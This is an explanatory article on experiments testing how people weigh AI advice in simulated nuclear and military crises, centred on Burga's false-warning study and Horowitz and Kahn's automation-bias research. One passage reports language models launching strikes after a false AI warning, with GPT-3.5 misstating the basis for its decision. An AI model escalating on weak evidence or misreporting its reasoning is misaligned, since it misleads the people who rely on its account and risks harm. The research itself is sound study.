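# Survey experiments and wargames on AI decision aids in nuclear crises

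## What do these experiments test, and how do they work?

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a warning, an assessment or a recommended action but leaves the choice to them. Armed forces are building artificial intelligence (AI) into these aids for tasks from spotting targets to routing supplies, and some are exploring its use in the systems that detect a nuclear attack and those used to order a response. Researchers have begun to run experiments on how people act when an AI aid advises them in a simulated crisis. These test whether people follow the advice too readily or ignore it when it is right, and whether it leads to escalation, meaning a move to a higher level of force or threat. Few of these studies combine human participants, AI advice and a nuclear choice, so much of the evidence comes from conventional military tasks such as identifying a target.

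### The decision under simulation

The hardest case for a decision aid is launch on warning, ordering retaliation after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. In the United States, only the president can authorise it. Infrared satellites would detect the hot plume of a Russian missile about one minute after launch, according to a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. If the warning network identified an attack, the defense secretary, the country's most senior military officer and other commanders would give the president their assessment and the options for a response on an emergency call. The president could then choose a prepared war plan, confirm his identity with a code and send the order. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule it.

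The US Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of a long-range missile from Russian territory at around 30 minutes, and that of a missile from a submarine closer to US shores at perhaps half as long. To fire before the warheads strike, the United States would have to detect the attack, decide how to respond and launch within that time. The service reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, estimates that the president would have two to three minutes at best, after allowing time for officers to check for a false alarm and to launch the land-based missiles. Both figures rest on assumptions about how long each earlier step would take. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) quotes Bruce Blair, an expert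 on US nuclear command, who said that once the order goes out, firing would take two minutes for land-based missiles and 15 for submarines, with no way to reverse the order.

A president can also wait, because bombers can leave their bases early and missiles aboard submarines might survive an attack. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, distinguishes windows of hours or days from "highly constrained" windows of minutes. It also lists groupthink, information overload and cognitive biases, alongside haste, as causes of miscalculation. An experiment that gives participants ten minutes to answer a missile alert therefore tests a different decision from one that gives them an afternoon to manage a naval clash, even if the AI advice is identical in both.

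Chambers and colleagues divide the president's task into understanding the situation, developing and weighing courses of action, and directing the forces. A decision aid could contribute to the first two by providing a warning, an assessment or a recommendation. Suppose that satellites pick up a dozen heat signatures. A warning reports only that missiles have been launched. An assessment adds meaning, for instance that the missiles are probably heading for bomber bases and that there is an 80 percent chance that the attack is real. A recommendation proposes an act, such as launching now or holding fire until radar confirms the report. Readers of the experiments need to know which of these the participants received, because someone who retaliates after a false warning may have reasoned soundly from bad information, while someone who retaliates because the aid recommended it, despite contrary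 evidence from other sources, has let the aid take over the judgement.

### Relying on a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a study of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alert, and an error of commission by acting on wrong guidance from the machine. In a missile-warning centre, an officer who overlooks a real attack because the screen shows no alert has made an error of omission. An officer who reports an attack because the screen shows missiles that do not exist has made an error of commission, which could lead to an unintended war if the president believes the report.

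Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects machine output they should have followed. It too can lead to either a wrongful act or a failure to act. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement and shot it down.

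Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's accuracy. Whether people more often trust a machine too much or too little may change as the technology ages. Users of a new system tend to overestimate it and stop looking for its mistakes, while users of a mature one may doubt it even though it has become better than its reputation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a scholarly article on AI and nuclear deterrence, describes this pattern as a life cycle.

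Researchers can measure these errors only in tasks that have a correct answer. In a target-identification task, the designers know whether the target was hostile. In a nuclear scenario, they can decide that the alarm was false, but they have no correct answer for whether a leader should retaliate against a real attack. A study of that choice can therefore show that AI advice changed people's decisions without showing that it misled them.

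### Why researchers simulate the choice

No leader is known to have launched nuclear weapons on the advice of an AI system, and according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the integration of AI into nuclear forces is at too early a stage to assess empirically. The best-known similar case is from 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming US attack and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. That system did not use machine learning, and one officer's choice cannot show what other officers would have done, or what Petrov would have done with a machine he trusted more.

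According to *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025), the 1983 US wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. But a single game has no comparison group, so researchers can't tell whether changing one feature would have changed the ending.

### One controlled difference: the survey experiment

A survey experiment is a questionnaire that gives respondents different versions of a scenario at random, so that researchers can trace differences in the answers to the difference in the scenario. In an invented example, a thousand people read that satellites have detected missiles heading for their country, and a computer randomly assigns each person to one of two groups of 500. The control group, which provides the comparison, reads that human analysts judge the attack to be real. The treatment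 group reads the same judgement, word for word, from an AI system. Everyone then decides whether to order nuclear retaliation. In the control group, 100 people (20 percent) order it, compared with 150 (30 percent) in the treatment group.

Because chance decided which version each person read, both groups should have about the same mix of hawks, cautious people and AI enthusiasts. The only systematic difference left is the source of the judgement, and its estimated effect is the gap of 10 percentage points. Luck can also produce a gap. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where p is the share who retaliate and n the size of each group. Here it is about 2.7 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 15 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap.

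The meaning of the 10-point gap depends on what the control group read. If its members had read no judgement, the gap would combine the effect of an AI source with the effect of hearing from any source that the attack was real. Kahn and colleagues add a comparison in their conventional task. Respondents identify a target, receive advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and can then change their answer. Each person's first answer is the baseline for their second.

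### Interaction and consequences: the wargame

In a wargame, players, usually in teams, make decisions in a simulated conflict and, unlike survey respondents, face the consequences. Opponents react, teammates disagree, and early moves rule out some later ones. Rautenbach, who advocates wider use of wargames, argues that this immersion makes players behave more like real decision-makers, though how closely they do so is disputed. He distinguishes traditional military games from experimental wargames, in which researchers simplify the rules, vary one feature, such as the presence of an AI aid, and run the game dozens or even hundreds of times.

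Such numbers are hard to reach with human teams because each team makes one joint decision, so 20 teams of five people yield 20 observations, not 100. With the invented rates from above and ten teams in each group, two control teams and three treatment teams would retaliate. The gap is still 10 points, but the standard error is now about 19 points, so luck could easily account for the whole difference. A small wargame can show how a team came to trust or dismiss an aid, which a questionnaire seldom can, but it is poorly suited to detecting a modest effect.

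Some researchers have language models, AI systems trained to produce text, play the wargames in place of people. Those games give evidence about the advice a model might offer, but not about whether a human leader would take it.

### What governments have promised

Governments have responded to the prospect of AI in nuclear command mainly by promising to keep a human in the decision. The US Department of Defense considers a human "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorise a weapon system's targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it.

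In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its formal statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress wrote a version of the principle into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). Of the three, only the 2022 text covers the actions that inform the president. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision and the act covers only its execution, so an AI system that told a leader an attack was under way would be compatible with either.

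The US pledge has survived a change of administration. The Pentagon chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" in 2026, so the 2022 posture review is the last full one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). But in May 2026 the Trump administration told members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would retain a human in the loop "in all cases", for both informing and executing the president's decision.

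It is unclear whether the United States or China has taken any step in line with their 2024 statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November 2026. President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). "SI", for superintelligence, is the administration's term for AI. Bessent's account covers military decisions in general. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has publicly explained how it would work.

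Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan have made their own statements in favour of human control. But Russia has opposed using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it. According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear-armed states had no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations as of July 2026.

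Even a precise promise to keep a human in the loop would settle only who decides. NTI (2025) reports a concern among its advisers that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient for nuclear security. A president who approved whatever an AI system recommended would still be in the loop. The experiments test how likely people are to defer to AI in this way.

### The studies

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave the target-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, though the Chinese and Russian samples included only urban residents. Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with cadets from a compulsory course at West Point, and 236 of the 529 they invited completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Rautenbach points to a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command systems by the Institute for Security and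 Technology, a US research group, but it was not an experimental wargame as he defines the term.

| Study | Method | Participants | AI contribution | Type of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn (2024) | Survey experiment | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Assessment: an algorithm's identification of a target, compared with a human analyst's | Conventional |
| Kahn and colleagues | Survey experiment | 236 West Point cadets, compared with 702 members of the public | Assessment: the same as in Horowitz and Kahn | Conventional |
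| Institute for Security and Technology | Tabletop exercise | Exercise players | AI built into nuclear command systems | Nuclear |

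## Does a false AI warning lead people to order a nuclear strike?

Only one experiment seems to combine human participants, an AI warning and a choice about launching nuclear weapons. In the last round, an AI system reported a probable North Korean attack that the rest of the evidence did not support. *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao Burga's summary of the experiment, reports that nearly a third of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then ordered a pre-emptive nuclear strike, compared with about one in eleven of those with no AI.

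The experiment was Burga's undergraduate honours thesis at Brown University, according to *Tao Burga*, his profile at IAPS, a think tank he later joined. He shared the manuscript online and said he might seek publication, but no journal version has been found. Its results warrant caution because the study was small and outside reviewers have not checked it.

### Five crises and 25 indicators

Burga based the scenario on the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983. His 113 participants had an average age of 27. About two-thirds reported no significant relevant expertise, and about eight (7 percent) reported expertise in nuclear security.

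Each participant worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, reading 25 early-warning indicators for each. A low-risk indicator might report "no abnormalities", while a high-risk one described a sudden near-silence in communications, which could mean the enemy had moved to secure channels before attacking. Participants then estimated the chance of a North Korean launch, from 0 to 100 percent, and decided whether to launch a pre-emptive strike. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis, or about four seconds per indicator, which complicates any conclusion about how AI affects people's use of time.

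The control group saw only the indicators. The other two groups also saw a risk assessment that Burga presented as coming from a language model with extra training on military and nuclear security data. He had manipulated the assessments to control when the AI agreed with the indicators and when it contradicted them. The supposed AI used only the 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves, so it had no secret information that might have justified a different conclusion.

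The first four crises were practice, presented in random order. After each decision, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge their own accuracy and the AI's. One of the two AI groups, here called the reliable-AI group, used a version that Burga named the "Robust AI", whose assessment roughly matched the outcome all four times. The other, here called the faulty-AI group, used his "Brittle AI", which made one obvious mistake by reporting a very high risk in a low-risk crisis.

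In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Burga measured automation bias as the difference in launch rates between the reliable-AI group and the control group.

Participants decided whether to strike first when the AI had predicted an attack but no sensor had reported missiles in flight. This differs from launch on warning. A leader in the participants' position might fear losing forces by waiting, but would not have to act before incoming warheads landed.

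Participants could also choose only whether to launch, so the experiment could not detect a less direct route to escalation that Burga describes. Leaders who believe a false warning might put their nuclear forces on alert, the other side might see this as hostile and do the same, and that response might then seem to confirm the original warning. Some participants, whether or not they launched, might have preferred to raise the alert level if they could have.

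### Eleven launches against three

Burga gave the launch rates in his summary but not the group sizes. The table uses the only division of 113 people into three groups that produces all three percentages. Those counts also reproduce a statistical result he reported for the faulty-AI group compared with the control group.

| Group | AI's record in practice | Participants | Launches in the last crisis | Launch rate |
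|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No AI | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Reliable AI | Roughly right all four times | 35 | 11 | 31.4% |
| Faulty AI | One obvious failure | 44 | 4 | 9.1% |

The launch rate was 22.6 percentage points higher in the reliable-AI group than in the control group, with a standard error of about 9 points and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 41 points. The data are therefore compatible with an AI warning adding anywhere from one to eight launches per 20 people. The standard error and interval are only approximate because the counts are low. If two of the 11 people who launched in the reliable-AI group had held fire, the gap would have been about 17 points and the interval would have included zero.

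*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments on support for nuclear strikes with nearly 3,000 American participants, who received no AI advice. It found that a substantial share of respondents would use nuclear weapons against Iranian civilians to shorten a ground war that the United States would win anyway. Since some people choose a nuclear strike in a questionnaire without AI advice, it isn't surprising that three of the 34 people in Burga's control group launched.

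There is reason to think the direction of Burga's result is right, even if its size is uncertain. He points to reviews that document automation bias in aviation, health care, industrial process control and military command. More recently, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants could answer difficult questions or decline to. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to the AI answered more questions but were right about a third as often as participants without it. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the AI less, but they still declined to answer far less often than participants without it. A quiz is very different from a nuclear crisis, but the result suggests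 that Burga's participants didn't defer to the AI merely because they had nothing at stake.

In Burga's experiment, the AI's warning also significantly raised the reliable-AI group's own estimates of the risk of attack, although the indicators gave no reason for the increase. Across the experiment, these risk estimates strongly predicted whether people launched. This suggests that the AI worked largely by persuading people that an attack was coming, and less by getting them to obey advice they doubted. But some people may have decided to launch and then given an estimate to match. The AI also delivered its assessment and its recommendation together, so the results can't show how many people would have launched after seeing the 67 percent figure without the advice to strike.

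Not everyone who followed the AI necessarily showed automation bias. The reliable-AI group had seen the system get all four previous crises roughly right. A layperson with four seconds per indicator might reasonably suspect that a specialised system had noticed a pattern they had missed. But four successes are weak grounds for starting a nuclear war when the evidence on the screen looks harmless. In calling this automation bias, Burga assumes that the indicators were clear enough for participants to overrule the AI.

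### Deference to a machine or to any adviser

Burga's study had no group that received the same warning from a human analyst, which he lists as a limitation. The 22.6-point gap may therefore reflect the influence of any credible advice, not of AI in particular.

Burga's data don't show whether people would have followed a human adviser as readily as the AI. A fourth group could have tested this by reading that an experienced intelligence officer put the risk at 67 percent and recommended a strike. If 31 percent of that group had launched too, the experiment would have shown that people defer to any confident adviser with a good record. If only 15 percent had launched, roughly 16 of the 22.6 points would have come from something particular to AI. People might even have followed the officer more readily than the AI.

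Keeping AI out of nuclear warning would remove much of the danger that Burga measured if people defer to machines in particular. But if they defer to any adviser who sounds sure, a mistaken general would be just as dangerous, and safeguards would have to cover human briefings too, for example by requiring a second, independent assessment before anyone recommends a strike.

Kahn and colleagues made the comparison that Burga lacked, but in their conventional target-identification task. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment that made the same comparison outside the military. Its 572 participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and everyone who made a decision entered the lottery. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, or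 to decide alone. Neither kind of adviser changed how people split the money.

We can't infer from that result how people would respond to a missile warning, since a conversation about charity involves neither urgency nor a factual question that the adviser might answer better. But the design isolates the effect of talking to an AI rather than a person. The researchers also told everyone truthfully which one they were talking to, whereas Burga's participants read assessments that no AI had produced. Some may have suspected this, which would have weakened the effect of the warning.

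A nuclear version of Burga's study would need many more people. If 31 percent launched on an AI's advice and 21 percent on the same advice from a human, researchers would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

### Does seeing one failure protect people?

The faulty-AI group received the same false warning in the last crisis as the reliable-AI group, but only four of its 44 members launched. Their risk estimates did not differ significantly from those of the control group. Burga concludes that seeing the AI fail "inoculated" them against automation bias, and recommends training operators in simulations that show them different kinds of AI failure. He calls the evidence for this tentative.

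His best support comes from comparing the two AI groups. The faulty-AI group launched 22 percentage points less often than the reliable-AI group, with an interval of roughly 5 to 40 points. This evidence is about as strong as the evidence for the main effect, and it depends on the same 11 launches. If the reliable-AI group's high launch rate was partly due to chance, both the main effect and the drop in the faulty-AI group are smaller than they look.

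Burga also compared the faulty-AI group with the control group and found no significant difference in launch rates, but with groups this small, that is weak evidence that the rates were equal. The interval for the difference runs from about 13 percentage points below the control group to 13 above it. People who had seen the AI fail might have launched more than twice as often as people who had no AI, and the experiment would probably have missed it.

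The experiment also does not show how long the protection lasts. At most three other crises, or about five minutes of decision time, came between the AI's mistake and the test. An officer in a warning centre might see the system fail in training in January and face a real alarm in November, after months in which it worked perfectly. Burga suggests that months or years of good experience could build far deeper trust than four practice rounds can. The reliable-AI group's behaviour supports this concern, since only four rounds may have been enough to make some of its members trust a bad warning. To find out whether the effect fades, researchers would have to bring participants back weeks later, after a long run of accurate assessments.

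The AI also made much the same mistake during practice as in the test, reporting a high risk while the indicators looked harmless. Participants may have learned to recognise that pattern, in which case the training might not help them with a different failure, such as a missed attack or a false warning that some of the other evidence appears to confirm. Burga's recommendation to show operators several kinds of failure therefore makes sense, although he tested only one.

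Training of this kind could also make people distrust AI too much. In the last crisis, the right response was to disregard the AI. People who carefully weighed its warning against the indicators would have held fire, but so would people who had simply stopped listening to it, so the launch rate can't distinguish good judgement from algorithm aversion. To separate them, Burga would have needed another crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were ambiguous.

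An invented example shows what undue distrust would look like. Suppose other evidence suggests a 10 percent chance of attack. An AI with separate information raises the alarm before 90 percent of real attacks and in 10 percent of harmless crises. By Bayes' rule, its alarm should raise the estimate to 50 percent, which is 0.1 × 0.9 divided by (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). Now suppose people learn from its failures that it raises the alarm in 40 percent of harmless crises. Its alarm should then raise the estimate to only 20 percent. That is still double the starting figure, so someone who leaves the estimate at 10 percent has overreacted to the failures.

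In Burga's experiment, participants lost little by ignoring the AI because they could read everything it had used. Real systems might process thousands of signals that no person could check in time, so people who ignored such a system would lose information.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites research showing that a single poor recommendation can cause people to lose too much trust in an algorithm. To keep one error from putting participants off, the researchers in that experiment told them that the AI was right 85 percent of the time but might miss images that looked easy to a person. Kahn and colleagues caution, based on their conventional task, that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion.

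Petrov's case has the same ambiguity. He doubted the alarm in 1983 partly because the Soviet warning system was new and little tested, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). His distrust led him to the right answer because the alarm was false, but it could also have led him to dismiss a real attack. Whether that would have been a disaster depends on one's view of launch on warning, since a state that can retaliate after an attack loses less by doubting a true alarm than by believing a false one. Designers of training for nuclear operators might therefore accept some undue distrust if it meant fewer false alarms reached a leader. They would still need to know how much undue distrust the training caused, and they can't learn that from Burga's experiment.

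### The same crises with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Burga also gave the survey to two OpenAI language models, running each one ten times in each of the three conditions. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the last crisis. After the warning from a reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 explained its decision by describing the indicators themselves as high-risk, without mentioning the AI. These results are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, and ten runs of one model at one setting are weak evidence about other models.

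More recent nuclear simulations tend to test language models without human participants. In a study led by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played through simulated nuclear crises (King's College London, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, 2026). Computer Weekly points out that the study did not directly evaluate how humans interact with AI in decisions about nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) likewise tests language models' tendencies in scenarios ranging from escalation to arms control.

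### The search for a second experiment

There are no known replications of Burga's experiment, and no other known controlled experiments in which people decide whether to launch after an AI warning. Burga offered to share his materials and suggested that others repeat the study with security experts and with a group that receives human advice.

The closest later work is a workshop on human and machine bias in nuclear decisions, held by the European Leadership Network (2026), a security think tank. The participants came from the think tank's network of younger professionals and included military advisers. They held structured discussions and tried a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI inputs.

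## Do people treat AI intelligence differently from human intelligence?

Burga's nuclear experiment had no group that received the same warning from a human analyst, so it can't show whether people defer to machines in particular. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his co-authors have made that comparison in conventional scenarios. In one study, security experts were less willing to use force when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. In another, members of the public identified aircraft, and whether they preferred an algorithm or a human analyst depended on how much training each had received.

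### What the word "AI" changes

Researchers who compare sources change only who is said to have produced a report, as in the invented missile survey earlier. But someone who reads the label "AI" may assume that the analysis was quick, that it covered more images than a person could look at, that it might contain an odd mistake no analyst would make, or that nobody will answer for it if it is wrong. The experiment measures the combined effect of these assumptions, which have different remedies. Evidence of accuracy might reassure someone who expects errors, but it would do little for someone who worries that no one is accountable.

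### Experts deciding on the use of force

In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments in which US national security experts made decisions in crises between states. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had. If a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, they thought retaliation was more deserved when the weapon used AI than when the accident involved only human operators.

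The first result does not necessarily show algorithm aversion, because a crisis scenario has no correct answer and the experts may have been wise to wait. An AI system without a long record gives a leader less reason to strike than analysts whose work officials have checked for years.

AI intelligence would not necessarily calm every crisis, because experts who discount AI analysis would also discount it when it is reassuring. Suppose human officers report an incoming attack and an AI system concludes that the alarm is false. A leader who trusts the AI less than a human analyst would be less reassured by its conclusion, and so more likely to retaliate. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's finding makes this plausible, but it comes from a conventional crisis, so applying it to a nuclear alarm is an inference.

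The experts were more willing to retaliate after an accident caused by machine error than after one caused by human error. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg interpret this as a sign that practitioners forgive machines less readily than people. The experts may instead have blamed the rival's government for negligence in fielding a weapon it could not control. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some respondents that the rival had tested the weapon thoroughly. If the experts still wanted to retaliate more than after a human error, they would be reacting to the machine's involvement rather than to negligence.

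A leader's beliefs about the other side matter a great deal when an accident happens. The Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, which summarises a presentation by Lin-Greenberg, gives this as the reason for the research, since theories of how states behave often rest on what leaders perceive, rightly or wrongly, about a rival. These experts' answers suggest that blaming a deadly incident on a software fault could worsen a crisis, even though a government may expect that explanation to defuse it.

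### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave members of the public a task with a right answer. About 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (China, Japan, South Korea, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, Australia and the United States) had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

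Military personnel face similar tasks in real operations. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of the Patriot, a US air-defence missile, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

Participants first learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed five easier test rounds and five harder ones. In these rounds they had either ten or seven seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

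After each first answer, an adviser usually suggested an identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The adviser was either an algorithm or a human analyst. It had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing and training. Its advice was either right or wrong. The eight combinations were assigned at random, along with a ninth condition with no advice, in which the first answer stood.

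Suppose an invented respondent, Maya, gets advice from an algorithm in five of the easier rounds.

| Round | The aircraft is | Maya's first answer | Algorithm's advice | Maya's second answer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enemy | Friendly | Enemy | Enemy | Correct use |
| 2 | Friendly | Friendly | Enemy | Enemy | Automation bias |
| 3 | Enemy | Friendly | Enemy | Friendly | Algorithm aversion |
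| 4 | Friendly | Friendly | Enemy | Friendly | Correct rejection |
| 5 | Enemy | Enemy | Enemy | Enemy | None: the advice agreed with her |

The labels come from Kahn and colleagues, who later gave the task to West Point cadets. Because the task has only two possible answers, either Maya or the algorithm must be right whenever they disagree. In round 2 she abandoned a correct answer for bad advice (automation bias), and in round 3 she kept a wrong answer despite good advice (algorithm aversion). Each error occurred in one of her four disagreements, or 25 percent. But automation bias was possible only in rounds 2 and 4, when the algorithm was wrong, so her rate is 50 percent of those rounds. Her rate of algorithm aversion is also 50 percent of the rounds in which it was possible, 1 and 3. Studies that use different denominators can therefore report very different rates for the same behaviour.

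In round 5, Maya kept her answer after correct advice, but only because the advice confirmed it. Counting every unchanged answer after correct advice as algorithm aversion would exaggerate how often people reject the algorithm's advice. Even in round 3, she may have had nothing against the algorithm and simply felt sure of what she had seen.

Horowitz and Kahn's main measure is simpler. They count how often people "switched", meaning that their second answer differed from their first. Maya switched twice in five rounds, which helped her once and hurt her once. Switching therefore measures how much people rely on advice, including when they are right to do so.

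### What moved people's answers

Participants switched answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The experiment made right and wrong advice equally likely, so the advice contradicted their first answer in only about half of those rounds. If participants never switched when the advice agreed with them, they switched in about 46 percent of disagreements.

Participants often had good reason to listen to the adviser. In the practice rounds, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five aircraft, or 53 percent, when guessing would produce 50 percent. People who know they are close to guessing should listen to an adviser with extensive testing and training. Here they gained nothing by doing so, because the adviser described as well tested was also right only half the time. The experiment shows how people respond to a claim of competence, but not whether they would benefit from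 an aid that deserved the claim.

Participants switched most often when a well-tested human analyst advised them. When the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for an algorithm than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an inexperienced analyst, whom they expect to make human mistakes. Kahn and colleagues found no significant difference between human and algorithmic advisers among the cadets.

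Describing the adviser as extensively tested had a small effect, raising switching by about 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an algorithm and 1.6 points when it was a human. Among people whose general trust in AI was below the median, the amount of testing the algorithm had undergone made little difference, while those above the median were substantially more likely to switch when it was well tested. Publishing test results might therefore mainly persuade people who already trust AI.

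Difficulty mattered more. Switching was 3.5 points higher in the harder rounds with an algorithm as adviser and 4.1 points higher with a human, so people seem to rely more on either kind of adviser when a task is hard. But the harder rounds always came after the easier ones, so tiredness or a growing habit of taking the advice could explain part of the increase.

People's experience of their own ability also affected how they used advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after more than 25 percent of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 18 percent for those who got them all right. But when the advice came from the well-tested human analyst, the rate was around 24 percent however well participants had done in practice.

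### The curve by knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it about right. They compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

One study scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1. A two-question quiz made up one-fifth of the score. Familiarity, such as having read about AI or heard about it from friends, made up two-fifths, and experience with programming and AI applications made up the other two-fifths. Holding participants' other characteristics constant, the estimated likelihood of switching after an algorithm's advice rose from 20 percent at the lowest score to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent at the highest. For familiarity alone, it rose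 from 19 to 29 percent, then fell to 22 percent.

The evidence for the right-hand side of this curve is weaker than for the left. The model's coefficients suggest that the 16 percent figure applies to a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86. At that score, the same coefficients give about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The data support a rise and then a fall in reliance, but they provide little evidence about AI experts.

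The position of the peak is also uncertain. Switching was highest near the average score of about 0.22 in the raw averages, but the peak is at about 0.42 in the fitted model, and three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31. The difference matters for training, because if the fitted model is right, a short introduction to AI would move most people towards more reliance. That assumes learning about AI causes the change, which is uncertain because Horowitz and Kahn did not assign anyone to learn about AI. People with more background may differ in other ways that the model does not capture.

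People who knew more about AI switched less, and there is some evidence that their knowledge also helped them judge when to switch. Horowitz and Kahn looked separately at people who had done poorly during practice. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the switches in response to an algorithm corrected a mistake, roughly what blind switching would achieve when the advice is right half the time. Among those with the most background, the share was nearly 70 percent.

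The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding has changed little since, especially outside the United States. If they are wrong, fewer people would score at the low end of the scale today, and the 2022 curve can't show whether those who moved up would now be at the peak or past it.

### How both results can hold

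Experts hold back when intelligence comes from AI, while the public follows an algorithm's advice in nearly half of disagreements. The same person could do both without changing their opinion of the machine, because they need to be surer before acting in one case than in the other.

A hypothetical officer thinks an algorithm is right 70 percent of the time and a trained analyst 85 percent. The officer looks at a blurred aircraft, leans towards "friendly" and puts the chance that it is an enemy at 45 percent. If the algorithm then identifies it as an enemy, the chance rises to about 66 percent by Bayes' rule, which is 0.45 × 0.7 / (0.45 × 0.7 + 0.55 × 0.3). The same advice from the analyst would raise it to about 82 percent. Both figures are above 50 percent, so either source's advice would lead the officer to change the answer to "enemy".

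Now the officer must decide whether to recommend a strike on a rival that may be preparing to attack. The officer considers a mistaken strike four times as bad as a missed attack, and so will recommend one only if the chance of an attack is above 80 percent, which is 4 divided by (4 + 1). The officer initially puts the chance at 50 percent. A report of preparations raises it to 70 percent if it comes from the algorithm and 85 percent if it comes from the analyst, so the officer recommends the strike only if the report comes from the analyst.

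If this explanation is right, the source should matter most when the other evidence leaves a decision-maker close to acting, and little when that evidence is overwhelming or very weak. The explanation could also help account for the launches in Burga's reliable-AI group, since some members may have estimated the AI's accuracy at far above 70 percent after the practice rounds.

The two studies also agree more than their headline results suggest. When Horowitz and Kahn described both advisers as well tested, the public switched answers more often on the human's advice. Experts who read about intelligence analysts probably picture trained professionals, so it makes sense to compare their responses with the public's responses to the well-tested human rather than the novice.

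Differences between the participants could instead explain the results. Security experts may know more about AI than the public does, in which case the falling part of the curve would predict that they rely on it less. Neither study can rule this out because each gave one kind of task to one kind of participant. Researchers could test this by giving the same experts both the aircraft task and the crisis task.

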